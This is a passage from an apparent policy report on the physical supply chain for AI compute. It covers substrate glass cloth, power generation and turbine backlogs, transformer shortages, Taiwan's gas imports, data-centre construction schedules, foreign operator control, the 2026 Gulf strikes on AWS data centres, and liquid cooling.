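That is about the distance between neighbouring solder bumps, so the board would bend and some joints would crack. If low-expansion cloth brought the board's expansion figure down to 7, the mismatch would fall to 0.04 mm. Larger packages need this cloth more, because the mismatch grows with their width.

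Nittobo's glass cloth became scarce in 2025, as makers of AI accelerators competed for it with makers of phones and memory chips. The company is building more capacity in Fukushima and expects to start using it in 2027. Apple and other buyers have looked for new suppliers in Taiwan and China, but the glass is hard to melt and spin into fine fibres without bubbles. A flaw may show up only after the cloth has been built into an expensive package.

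No company dominates finished substrates in the same way, although Ibiden leads in substrates for AI accelerators. The Japanese state-backed fund that bought the photoresist maker JSR also led a takeover of the substrate maker Shinko in 2025. The United States makes very few advanced substrates. Absolics, a Korean-owned company with a plant in Georgia, is trying to replace the cloth-and-resin core with a solid sheet of glass. Glass-core substrates would not need Nittobo's cloth in the core, but they still need insulating film.

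Glass cloth keeps longer than the film, and each accelerator uses only a small amount, so a country could afford to store enough for several years of production. It would instead need an approved second supplier for the film. Approving one costs least before a new packaging plant opens, when its engineers have to test every material anyway.

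## Electricity supply and grid equipment

A one-gigawatt site that runs all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity, about a quarter of what Ireland consumes. Supplying it takes generators, fuel, power lines and transformers, and most countries import at least some of these. In late 2026, a new customer of the American turbine maker GE Vernova could expect to wait until about 2031 for a large gas turbine, which is longer than a fab usually takes to build.

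### From fuel to rack

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a shaft that turns a generator. On its own, it converts roughly 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, which raises the figure to about 60 percent.

The generator produces electricity at around 20 kilovolts, and a step-up transformer raises this to several hundred for the transmission line. A higher voltage delivers the same power with a smaller current, and so loses less of it as heat:

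loss = (power / voltage)² × resistance

Raising the transmission voltage from 20 to 345 kilovolts cuts the power lost in the lines about 300-fold. Near the data centre, a substation lowers the voltage, and smaller transformers at the building reduce it to a few hundred volts for the servers. At each stage, switchgear (large switches and circuit breakers) disconnects any equipment that develops a fault.

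If the grid fails, batteries carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start. A gigawatt of diesel generators burns about 270,000 litres an hour. Two days would take 13 million litres, or several hundred tanker loads, so diesel can cover an outage from a storm or a broken line but not a long loss of imported fuel.

### Energy, connection and security of supply

A country can have plenty of electricity and still be unable to connect a data centre. France exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported in 2024, enough to run ten one-gigawatt sites. Each site also needs lines and substations that can carry its load in the busiest hours of the year. In Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of all electricity, the grid operator effectively stopped accepting new ones around Dublin in 2021.

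Before approving a connection, a grid operator studies whether the new load would overload any line or transformer, and it may have to build more lines and transformers. A site can sometimes connect sooner if it agrees to use its own generators at peak times. If those times totaled 50 hours a year, the site would use its generators for only 0.6 percent of the year.

Compute independence also requires fuel and equipment that no foreign party can withhold. Taiwan normally has enough electricity and connects its fabs reliably, but it generates much of its power from imported gas.

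### Comparing the ways to generate power

The times and costs below are rough, and they vary a good deal between countries.

| Option | Time to power | Cost | Reliability | Foreign content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines, combined cycle | 4–6 years for a new buyer | $2,000–3,000 a kilowatt, plus fuel | High, if the site has a spare turbine | American, German and Japanese makers; often imported gas |
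| Engines and small turbines | 1–3 years | Similar to buy; more fuel | Very high with many units | Several American and European makers; gas |
| Fuel cells | Under 2 years | Expensive to buy; cells need replacing about every 5 years | Very high with many units | Chinese scandium; gas |
| New nuclear | 6–15 years | Highest to build, low fuel cost | Runs more than 90% of the time | Enriched uranium, much of it Russian |
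| Solar with batteries | 1–3 years | Cheap except in long dull spells | Needs backup | Mostly Chinese panels, batteries and inverters |

Many small generators can be more reliable than a few big ones. For example, a site might need 1,000 megawatts and use machines that are each out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. With three 500-megawatt turbines, the site falls short whenever at least two are out, which is 0.7 percent of the time, or 64 hours a year. With sixty 20-megawatt engines, it falls short only when more than ten are out, which is under two hours a year. The engines are more reliable even though they have 20 percent spare capacity and the turbines have 50 percent. However, the engines may all depend on one gas pipeline, in which case a pipeline failure could stop them all at once.

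Small turbines waste fuel, but waiting for a more efficient plant costs far more. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units, fuel costs about $36 per megawatt-hour at 38 percent efficiency and $22 at 62 percent, a difference of about $120 million a year at one gigawatt. Dylan Patel estimates that a whole site costs $50 billion, or more than $800 million a month over five years, so a one-month delay costs as much as almost seven years of wasted fuel. At three times the gas price, which is more typical of countries that import liquefied gas, a one-month delay would still cost more than two years of wasted fuel.

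Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy, the leading American maker, can deliver them within months, but its cells use scandium, which comes mainly from China. China requires a licence to export scandium and yttrium, another rare earth, which is used in the heat-resistant coatings on turbine blades.

Nuclear power is the best of these options for withstanding a fuel cut-off. A reactor needs new fuel only every 18 to 24 months, and its operator can store several years' worth in a small building. But new plants take a very long time to build. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost about $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts, or $16,000 a kilowatt. A country that already has reactors can benefit sooner by keeping old ones open.

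Solar power needs no fuel, but supplying a constant load takes a lot of equipment. Suppose a sunny site gets a quarter of its panels' rated output on average, and the sun covers the full load for eight hours a day. For a one-gigawatt load, the batteries have to deliver the other 16 gigawatt-hours. If they lose 10 percent of what goes into them, the panels must produce

8 + 16 / 0.9 ≈ 26 gigawatt-hours a day

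Running the site on solar panels and batteries would take about 4.3 gigawatts of panels, spread over roughly 90 square kilometres. At $1 a watt for panels and $150 a kilowatt-hour for batteries, the equipment would cost about $6.7 billion. The supply would still fall short after a few cloudy days, so the site would also need gas or diesel generators, although they would seldom run.

China makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels and around three-quarters of its battery cells. If it stopped selling them, installed panels and batteries would keep working for years. Inverters, which convert direct current from panels and batteries for the grid, are riskier because many connect to the internet for updates and monitoring. A manufacturer or an intruder could in principle switch off many at once. Since 2025, Lithuania has restricted Chinese manufacturers' remote access to larger solar,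 wind and battery sites, which is much cheaper than replacing the equipment.

### The queue for gas turbines

GE Vernova's gas turbine order book roughly doubled in a year. GE Vernova (2025) reported 62 gigawatts under contract in the autumn of 2025, counting both firm orders and reservations of factory slots. Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the total reached 116 gigawatts by July 2026, when the company was taking reservations for 2031. In its October results, GE Vernova (2026) put the total at 122 gigawatts and expected at least 130 by the end of the year.

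Output is much smaller. In the second quarter of 2026 the company signed 20 gigawatts of orders and reservations and shipped three, according to Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*. At that pace it ships 12 gigawatts a year. In July GE Vernova (2026) was aiming for an annual rate of 20 gigawatts in the third quarter, then 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. The time needed to clear the queue is

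years to clear = gigawatts under contract / gigawatts shipped per year

| Maker | Under contract | Yearly output | Years to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW, with reservations | 12 GW, at the pace of the second quarter of 2026 | 10 |
| GE Vernova | 122 GW, with reservations | 20 GW, planned | 6 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW, firm orders only | 15–16 GW, expected in 2026 | 4.5 |
| Siemens Energy | 90–100 GW, with reservations (forecast) | 15–16 GW, expected in 2026 | About 6 |

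The ten-year estimate is probably too high because its annual figure is based on only one quarter's shipments. If GE Vernova meets its targets and makes 20 gigawatts in 2027 and about 27 in 2029, it will ship 106 gigawatts between October 2026 and the end of 2030. The remaining 16 gigawatts would take until the middle of 2031. This is consistent with chief executive Scott Strazik's statement in July that the company was more than halfway to being fully contracted for 2031. Any delay in the expansion would also delay deliveries to later customers.

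The German company Siemens Energy has a queue of 69 gigawatts, which looks much shorter than GE Vernova's because it leaves out reservations. S&P Global reports that the company expected 90 to 100 gigawatts, including reservations, by the end of its 2026 financial year. Relative to output, that is close to GE Vernova's position. Siemens Energy was already booked out until its 2028 financial year, and slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. The company estimates the wait at three years or more, according to *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026). A wait can be shorter than the time needed to clear the queue because some customers have asked for later delivery, which leaves gaps in the production schedule.

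Mitsubishi, the third large maker, had a backlog of 32 gigawatts by August, up from 23 in 2025. Jaffe also gives a figure of 35 gigawatts for Mitsubishi's large turbines. The company aims to double its 2024 production capacity, but its finance chief said this did not mean it would immediately seek twice as many orders.

Data centres have crowded out other turbine buyers. Siemens Energy's chief executive said that so much capacity was going to data centres and the United States that many other customers had postponed decisions. A one-gigawatt combined-cycle plant costing $2.5 billion adds only 5 percent to the cost of a $50 billion data centre, so the developer can pay a premium that a utility would struggle to justify to its customers. A government that wants turbines for a national programme may have to pay that premium too, or reserve a manufacturing slot years before it has chosen a site.

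### Why turbine makers expand slowly

GE Vernova installed more than 200 machines in its factories in 2025 and added nearly 1,000 production workers, according to AllMind AI's *GEV Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. Its suppliers have to expand as well. The turbine blades nearest the flame work in gas hotter than their metal's melting point, so specialist foundries cast each one as a single crystal of nickel alloy with cooling channels inside. Few foundries can do this, and aircraft-engine makers compete for the same castings.

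Turbine makers also remember having too much capacity, which was the industry's main problem for most of the past decade, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Siemens Energy Posts Record Backlog* (2026). It is not the problem now, since Siemens Energy's gas business took orders worth 2.65 times its revenue in the quarter to June. Even so, an analyst cited by Jaffe said GE Vernova's expansion to 30 gigawatts would depend on firming up future orders. Siemens Energy said in November that demand could stay high through 2035, according to Penrod's *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (2026). Turbine makers would have good reason to build more if they came to believe this forecast, but a company with a large backlog also has a commercial interest in predicting high demand.

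The shortage of gas turbines has attracted other suppliers. Ansaldo Energia, an Italian maker, has returned to the American market (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Doosan Enerbility of South Korea sold its first large turbines to an American technology company in 2025. China has tested a 300-megawatt turbine of its own design, which matters more for the country's independence than for the world market.

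Developers can also start with smaller machines. GE Vernova took orders in 2025 for about 63 aeroderivative turbines, which are based on jet engines, according to MarketBeat. Strazik does not think small turbines compete directly with large ones for customers who plan over 20 years, but he expects them to sell well in the near term. In a letter to shareholders, GE Vernova describes them as "bridge power" that customers can use now, before adding large turbines and small nuclear reactors into the next decade. A developer who follows this path gets power sooner but pays for two sets of generators.

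An installed turbine depends on its maker for parts. Operators typically replace the hottest parts after three or four years of continuous running, so a turbine would keep working far longer after a ban on servicing than a fab would after losing its etching gas. After Western makers withdrew from Russia in 2022, Russian operators turned to local repairers and unofficial parts. A country can keep its turbines running for several more years by storing one full set of hot parts for each.

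### Transformers and core steel

A transformer has two copper coils wound around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field in the core, which produces a voltage in the other:

output voltage / input voltage = turns in output coil / turns in input coil

To reduce the energy lost as heat, makers build a transformer's core from thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals all point the same way. Insulated conductors called bushings carry the current through the wall of the transformer's tank.

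The figures below are for the United States, where the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie has studied the shortage in most detail. All except the last lead time are Wood Mackenzie's estimates, taken from POWER's *Transformers in 2026* and from *Transformer troubles* by Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske. The last lead time is a contractor's 2026 range reported by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

| | Power transformers | Generator step-up transformers | Distribution transformers |
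|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in demand since 2019 | 116% | 274% | 34% |
| Rise in price since 2019 | 77% | 45% | 78–95% |
| Lead time | 128 weeks (2025) | 144 weeks (2025) | 40–65 weeks for pad-mounted types (2026) |

Lead times for the largest equipment do not seem to have improved since those surveys. According to Foley & Lardner, a July 2026 review by CoBank, an American lender, found that some grid equipment that once took less than a year to be delivered now takes three or four years.

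The United States imports about 80 percent of its power transformers and half of its distribution transformers. In 2025 supply fell 30 percent short of demand for power transformers, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits*. American factories were therefore meeting only about

0.70 × 0.20 = 14 percent

of the country's demand. If imports stopped, the existing grid would keep working, because transformers last for decades, but the country could hardly expand it or replace the units that failed.

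American factories also depend on foreign inputs. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only domestic producer of grain-oriented steel, according to Foley & Lardner. Thomas and colleagues name AK Steel, which Cleveland-Cliffs bought in 2020. The company's output does not meet the industry's needs, so many transformer makers import the steel or partly finished cores. Building more transformer factories without making more of this steel domestically would replace imported transformers with imported steel. Steel is easier to stockpile than transformers, because each transformer has to suit a particular voltage and site.

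Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to new North American capacity since 2023. Siemens Energy expects to start production in Charlotte, North Carolina, in early 2027 and eventually make 57 large transformers a year there. Hitachi Energy's $457 million plant in Virginia is due to become the country's largest by 2028. But Wood Mackenzie expects supply constraints to last well into the 2030s, because demand is also growing and experienced workers are scarce.

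GE Vernova agreed in October 2026 to pay $9 billion for one of its suppliers, Trench Group, a German company that makes bushings. Trench also sells to more than 800 utilities and large data-centre companies. If the deal closes in late 2027 as planned, some competitors may come to depend on GE Vernova for an essential part.

Data centres' demand for electrical equipment has grown fast. Their orders from GE Vernova came to $600 million in 2024 and $900 million in roughly the first nine months of 2025, according to Utility Dive. In the first half of 2026 they exceeded $5 billion.

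### Whether buying habits cause the shortage

Patrick Tarver, who owns the American transformer broker Bolt Electrical, told POWER that "there is not a shortage". He said he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the drawings. He thinks utilities wait longer because their approved-vendor lists and internal rules keep other manufacturers from reaching decision-makers.

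His figure is not directly comparable with the 128-week average, because approving the drawings also takes time, but the gap is still large. He also earns a 12 to 15 percent margin on the transformers he sells, so he has an interest in persuading utilities to look beyond their usual suppliers. POWER adds that large transformers are highly customised and many utilities have legitimate constraints, such as testing, cybersecurity and domestic-content rules.

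Both accounts could be partly right. A few buyers may get quick delivery from little-known factories, but the spare slots there would soon fill if every utility tried the same thing. The 77 percent rise in prices is good evidence of a shortage among approved makers, but weak evidence of one among the others. Thomas and colleagues also partly blame buyers, because American utilities often demand custom components even for small parts, which slows the factories down.

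A government can act on Tarver's complaint at little cost by approving several foreign makers in advance and requiring public projects to use a few standard designs. Standard designs also make spares practical. A one-gigawatt site might have four main transformers, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a year. Without a spare, one failure would idle a quarter of the site for two and a half years and waste about $6 billion of its capital cost. The expected loss is roughly $250 million a year, while a spare might cost $10 million.

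Switchgear also causes delays. Its lead time averaged 44 weeks in mid-2025, and the contractor cited by Foley & Lardner gives 52 to 80 weeks for medium-voltage types in 2026. A developer who gets a transformer in a year may still have to wait for the switchgear to connect it.

### Taiwan's imported gas

Every country that buys accelerators from TSMC relies on Taiwan's electricity supply. Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025, and gas now produces nearly half its power. Almost all of this gas arrives by ship as a liquid, and Taiwan's stocks are reported at about 11 days of normal use. Qatar supplied roughly a third of it before the war of 2026. The buffer-time formula gives

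11 / (1/3) = 33 days

for the loss of Qatar alone, plus perhaps two weeks for cargoes already at sea.

Qatar's gas plants shut down for more than 100 days, which also cut off its helium, and gas shipments were still well below normal in November. Taiwan's fabs still kept running, so Taiwan must have found other gas, used less, or both. As with helium, this is evidence that a rich buyer can cope with losing one supplier when others are still selling. Poorer importers can't count on this. When Europe replaced Russian gas in 2022, Pakistan lost cargoes to higher bidders and suffered blackouts.

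A blockade of Taiwan would cut off all its gas suppliers at once, and its gas stocks would last 11 days. If the government halved gas use, they would last 22 days, but the island would lose about a quarter of its electricity. TSMC uses around a tenth of the island's electricity, so the government could probably keep its fabs running by cutting off other users. Coal stocks usually last more than a month, but coal is imported too. Even if the power lasted a month, TSMC could finish only about a third of the leading-edge wafers it had in progress, since each takes about three months.

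Taiwan plans to raise its gas stocks to 14 days by 2027, which helps only a little. Liquefied gas is hard to store for long because it needs large insulated tanks and some of it constantly boils off. Reopening reactors would help more in a long blockade, because they could run for many months on the fuel already inside them.

### Trading power for chip efficiency

China's domestic accelerators need more electricity for the same work, but cheap power can cancel out the extra cost. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 1.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while Huawei's Horinger site needs about 2.5 if its PUE is 1.2. Suppose that electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour in the United States and 5 cents in China. The yearly cost per H100-equivalent is then

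- United States: 1.6 × 8,760 × $0.08 ≈ $1,120
- China: 2.5 × 8,760 × $0.05 ≈ $1,100

China's chips could use about 1.6 times as much electricity before its power bill exceeded the American one.

Electricity is a small part of the total cost of a data center. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of continuous power costs $700 million a year, compared with about $10 billion a year for the site itself if the owner writes it off over five years. Doubling the electricity bill would raise the total by less than 7 percent.

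China's larger advantage is how quickly it can supply the additional power. The chips in Huawei's reported plan for 2026, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, would need 1.2 gigawatts at Horinger's efficiency and 0.77 at New Carlisle's. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. Much of that was solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time, but even a tenth of the total would cover the extra 0.43 gigawatts about 90 times over. An American developer seeking the same amount might have to wait for turbines.

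Operators can also use plentiful power to run each chip faster. A chip's power use rises with its speed and with the square of its voltage, and higher speeds need higher voltages. If voltage has to rise in proportion to speed, power rises with the cube of speed, so a 10 percent gain takes

1.1³ ≈ 1.33

times the power, and the cooling system has to remove a third more heat. The gain is smaller still when a model spends most of its time waiting for memory.

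Extra power can't make up for the additional silicon and memory that weaker chips need. Huawei's Ascend 910C chips use about 1,600 mm² of silicon to match the peak performance of one H100, whose single die measures 814 mm². With yields of 40 percent for Huawei and 67 percent for Nvidia, Huawei needs more than three times as many wafers for the same compute. It also needs ten stacks of high-bandwidth memory where the H100 uses five. China is short of both silicon and memory. A training run spread over more chips also loses more time to communication between them.

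## Data-centre construction, servers and networking

A data-centre developer needs land, permits, power, equipment and accelerators for each site, and a delay in any of them can leave the others idle. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites still go from empty land to operation in under two years. But a foreign company often owns the finished site, runs it or supplies most of the equipment in it.

### From empty land to a working site

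The work usually runs in this order:

1. The developer finds a large plot near power lines and fibre cables, applies for permits and asks the grid operator for a connection.
2. It orders the equipment with the longest lead times.
3. Builders put up the shell.
4. Electricians and pipefitters install switchgear, batteries, generators and cooling.
5. Technicians move in the racks and connect the network.
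6. Commissioning engineers test each system alone and then all of them together. They use heaters to imitate the servers' load, then cut the grid supply to check that the batteries and generators take over.

The schedule below is for the first building of a large American site, with the grid connection already agreed. The equipment lead times come from *Supply chain* (2026), a survey by the construction consultancy Linesight. Epoch AI allows 150 days, or about 21 weeks, between a finished roof and first operation. The other durations are assumptions.

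| Step or item | Time needed | Needed by | Start or order by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | 26 weeks (assumed) | Week 26 | Week 0 |
| Shell | 40 weeks (assumed) | Week 66 | Week 26 |
| Cooling plant | Up to 40 weeks | Week 66 | Week 26 |
| Switchgear and battery systems | Up to 40 weeks | Week 66 | Week 26 |
| Large backup generators | Up to 105 weeks | Week 79 | 26 weeks before the start |
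| Fitting-out, racks and network | 13 weeks | Week 79 | Week 66 |
| Commissioning | 8 weeks (assumed) | Week 87 | Week 79 |

The last column comes from

latest order date = week needed − lead time

The generators must be ordered by week 79 − 105 = −26, half a year before the developer starts on permits. They are therefore on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the opening date, and finishing the shell early would not help. If the developer waits for its permits and orders the generators in week 26, they arrive in week 131 and the building opens in week 139, a year late. On a $50 billion site written off over five years, that delay could waste $10 billion if everything else is already in place.

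The critical path depends on the buyer and the region. Linesight puts lead times for large generators at 85 to 90 weeks in Asia-Pacific and the Gulf. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* says medium-voltage switchgear can take 80 weeks in North America, twice Linesight's figure. With that lead time, switchgear ordered in week 26 would delay this building by 40 weeks. New main transformers would take longer than the generators, at an average of 128 weeks. Accelerators may take longest of all for a buyer without a contract, since chips became the main constraint in 2026.

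Developers can beat this schedule. At Abilene, thousands of people worked around the clock and had buildings running in 12 months, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Large generators took 60 to 70 weeks to arrive in 2024, so a developer building that fast has to order them early, take over someone else's order or open without full backup. Opening without full backup is reasonable for training, which can resume from a saved copy, but not for a hospital's AI system. Building so quickly may also have contributed to the faults in power and cooling equipment that took the Abilene site offline for days at a time during its first winter.

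Developers often order equipment late because they don't yet have a tenant. Wylie (2026) explains in *Long Lead Equipment* that they want to settle the design first, while manufacturers want a commitment before they reserve a production slot. Manufacturers also favour large, familiar buyers. Wylie recommends that the owner buy the main equipment directly and have the contractor install it, with compensation clauses for late delivery. A government is well placed to do this and could order equipment before choosing its sites, as it could with turbines.

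Many American projects are behind schedule. Sightline Climate, a research firm, projected that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity planned for 2026 would be late, according to Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. Nowak (2026), in *Up to half of US data centers planned for 2026 will not*, blames the delays on reliance on Chinese electrical equipment. Weak demand is an unlikely cause, because 97 percent of the capacity under construction already had tenants.

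### What fills the building besides accelerators

| Equipment | Leading makers | Main places of manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and racks | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn (Taiwan) | Taiwan, Mexico, United States |
| Server power supplies | Delta, Lite-On (Taiwan) | Thailand, China, Taiwan |
| Network switches | Nvidia, Arista, Cisco (United States) | Southeast Asia, Mexico, Taiwan |
| Optical modules | InnoLight, Eoptolink (China), Coherent (United States) | China, Thailand, Malaysia |
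| Switchgear and battery systems | Schneider Electric (France), Siemens (Germany), Eaton and Vertiv (United States) | Europe, North America, China |
| Battery cells | CATL (China), Samsung SDI and LG (South Korea) | China, South Korea |
| Large generators | Caterpillar, Cummins (United States), Rolls-Royce's mtu (Germany) | United States, Europe, Asia |

Taiwanese companies assemble most of the world's AI servers. A typical Nvidia rack holds 72 accelerators and weighs more than a tonne, so the 417,000 accelerators in the earlier one-gigawatt example would fill about 5,800 racks. Assemblers mount the chips, attach the cooling plates, connect thousands of cables and test each rack at full load. Assembly is probably the easiest stage of the supply chain to move, since it needs no clean room and the Taiwanese companies already do it in Mexico and Texas. But a new assembly plant would import most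 of its boards, connectors and power supplies from Asia.

Nearly every server has a management controller, a small, separate chip that lets an operator restart the machine or replace its firmware remotely. Anyone who can install software on this chip can disable the server, so it is important for control despite its low price. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, designs most of these chips.

Copper cables work only over a few metres at these speeds, so longer connections use optical modules, which turn electrical signals into laser light and back. Suppose each accelerator has one connection to a network with three tiers of switches, and the network has the same capacity at every tier. There are then three links per accelerator, with a module at each end:

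417,000 × 3 × 2 ≈ 2.5 million modules

A real site may need fewer modules, because some links can use copper and one module can serve two links. If 2 percent of modules fail each year, the site needs 50,000 replacements annually. Chinese companies are among the largest suppliers, but modules are small and keep well, so an operator could store several years' worth of spares in one warehouse. Switches are harder to replace with domestic products, because the best ones use leading-edge chips made by TSMC.

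Batteries are useful even when the grid is working, because they can smooth sharp swings in a site's power use. These swings can occur during training, when thousands of accelerators calculate and then exchange results in step. Cruzes notes that the swings strain both backup systems and the grid.

According to Wylie, most long-lead equipment in Asia-Pacific data centres comes from Chinese factories, including transformers sold by the Western brands Schneider and Siemens. If China stopped exporting this equipment, new sites and repairs would be delayed.

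### Cost, labour and local opposition

Abilene has cost $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts of computing power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, or $38 million a megawatt. Stargate UAE, the first phase of a campus in Abu Dhabi, has a budget of $30 billion for one gigawatt, or $30 million a megawatt. The gap may be mostly due to different definitions of capacity. If the Emirati gigawatt includes cooling and other overheads, at a PUE of 1.2, the budget is $36 million for each megawatt of computing.

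Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a total cost of about $44 billion per gigawatt, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Linesight says long-lead equipment now accounts for 35 to 40 percent of capital cost. If that capital cost excludes the computers, as seems likely, long-lead equipment such as generators, switchgear and cooling plant costs around $5 billion per gigawatt. Paying 20 percent extra to get it sooner would add about 2 percent to the total cost of the site.

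Skilled workers are harder to secure with money. Abilene, with 129,000 residents, did not have enough of them, so Crusoe, the company managing construction, brought in workers from across the country, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Stargate* (2025). Introl puts the shortage of American construction workers at 439,000. That figure covers the whole industry and does little to show how scarce the workers a data centre needs most are, namely high-voltage electricians and commissioning engineers. A country building its first large site would probably have to bring in these specialists from abroad, and should have them train the people who will maintain the site.

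Residents have reasons to object to data centres. In Abilene, for example, the developers expected only 357 permanent jobs. Introl, a vendor's blog, counts 54 local moratoriums in the United States and $64 billion of blocked or delayed projects, though its figures warrant some caution. Governments can reduce delays by approving land in advance, as Britain does in its AI Growth Zones. Clancy and Naugle add that a hostile state could use information campaigns to amplify local anger about data centres and the power and water projects that serve them.

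### Control when the owner or operator is foreign

Even at Abilene, control is divided. Crusoe manages the development, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. When such companies build abroad, the host government gains physical access to the buildings, the power to tax and inspect them, and control of their electricity supply. It can shut the site down but may not be able to keep it running, which continuity requires.

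Cruzes separates legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to observe a system and to make, validate and act on decisions about it. A buyer can ask for each of these abilities in its contract.

| Ability | Possible contract term |
|---|---|
| Observe | Government engineers receive live data on power, cooling, servers and networks, and a record of every remote login |
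| Decide | Local managers choose which work has priority when capacity is short |
| Validate | Local staff try software updates on a few machines before installing them everywhere |
| Act | Local staff hold administrator access, encryption keys and spare parts, and the government can take over operation if the operator leaves |

The government has the most leverage before it grants land and power. But a contract can't exempt an American company from an American export order, and compensation would not restart the servers. Trained local staff who already hold the keys are therefore more useful than a large penalty clause.

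Some states let foreign operators run most of their computing and keep a smaller domestic core. Singapore runs more than 70 percent of its eligible government systems on commercial clouds but has its own national supercomputing centre, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). Estonia took a different approach in 2017, when it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of essential government data there under Estonian control. Such a "digital embassy" gives up domestic location to protect the data against an attack at home.

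### Attacks on data centres in the 2026 Gulf war

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which calls this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

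In April a further strike hit an Amazon facility in Bahrain, a day after Iran threatened American technology companies (Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*). In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said their cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's main infrastructure there. When *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) reported the claim, officials from Bahrain, the United States and Amazon had not responded.

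Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that AWS's Bahrain region was still effectively offline in September, and that AWS could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones. A zone is a group of data centres that AWS keeps separate so that a fire or power failure in one does not affect the others. If each zone had an independent 1 percent chance of being down, two or more of the three would be down together only 0.03 percent of the time. But an attacker can hit several zones on the same morning, and the March strikes knocked out two.

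Most customers recovered by moving to other regions. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* treats this as a challenge to the idea that keeping data at home makes a country sovereign. The challenge is strong for ordinary cloud services, which need little spare capacity. Large AI workloads are harder to move because another region would need thousands of idle accelerators, and few were idle in 2026. A country can cheaply protect its data and models by keeping copies abroad, but duplicating its computing capacity is much harder.

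American ownership probably made these sites more attractive targets. RUSI thinks Iran wanted to harm the Gulf states and the United States, and very probably did not know whether the buildings were used for military work. Domestic ownership would remove some of the motive for attacking them. However, a data centre that serves both civilians and the armed forces can be a lawful target if the military gain outweighs the civilian harm, whoever owns it. This is a good reason to keep defence models out of data centres that hospitals and banks rely on.

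The UAE's planned five-gigawatt campus will probably become a network of sites across the country, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials are considering underground halls, air defences, blast-resistant concrete, and more backup power and cooling. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned. But OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the campus, had not signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

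Spreading out the sites limits the loss from a single strike, but each site needs its own grid connection, defences and spares. Training across distant sites is also harder, because accelerators must exchange results constantly. A signal takes about half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through fibre, around 500 times as long as it takes to cross a 200-metre building.

Burying the servers does not protect the transformers, generators and cooling equipment, which usually stand outside, where a cheap drone can reach them. If an attack destroyed the generators but left every accelerator intact, replacing the generators could take two years at 2026 lead times. Building walls around the outdoor equipment and storing spares elsewhere would cost far less than moving a whole site underground, and the spares would also help after an ordinary fire.

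## Cooling and water

Nearly all of a chip's electricity turns into heat, so the one-gigawatt site in the earlier example, with a PUE of 1.2, must continuously remove 833 megawatts of heat from its computers. If an attack destroys a data centre's outdoor cooling equipment, the site has to shut down within minutes, even if every accelerator survives.

### Why dense racks need liquid

The heat that a moving fluid carries away is

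heat per second = mass per second × specific heat × temperature rise

or Q = m c ΔT. Water absorbs 4.18 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree, so removing 100 kilowatts with a 10-degree rise takes

100 / (4.18 × 10) ≈ 2.4 kilograms of water a second

Air is very light and absorbs only about 1 kilojoule per kilogram for each degree Celsius it warms, so removing the same heat takes 8.3 cubic metres of air a second. That air would move through the front of a single rack at about 7 metres a second. Doubling the airflow would take roughly eight times the fan power.

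Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks each use more than 190 kilowatts and have no fans, according to Zhou (2026), in *Cooling Becomes AI's Bottleneck and How Chinese Manufacturers Are Breaking In*. Their coolant is three parts water to one part propylene glycol. It can enter at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C, according to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. With that temperature rise, each rack needs about 5 kilograms of coolant a second. Older designs are hybrids, so the building needs both liquid and air cooling. In one version of the GB200 rack, liquid removes 115 of the 132 kilowatts of heat and air removes the other 17.

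### From the chip to the open air

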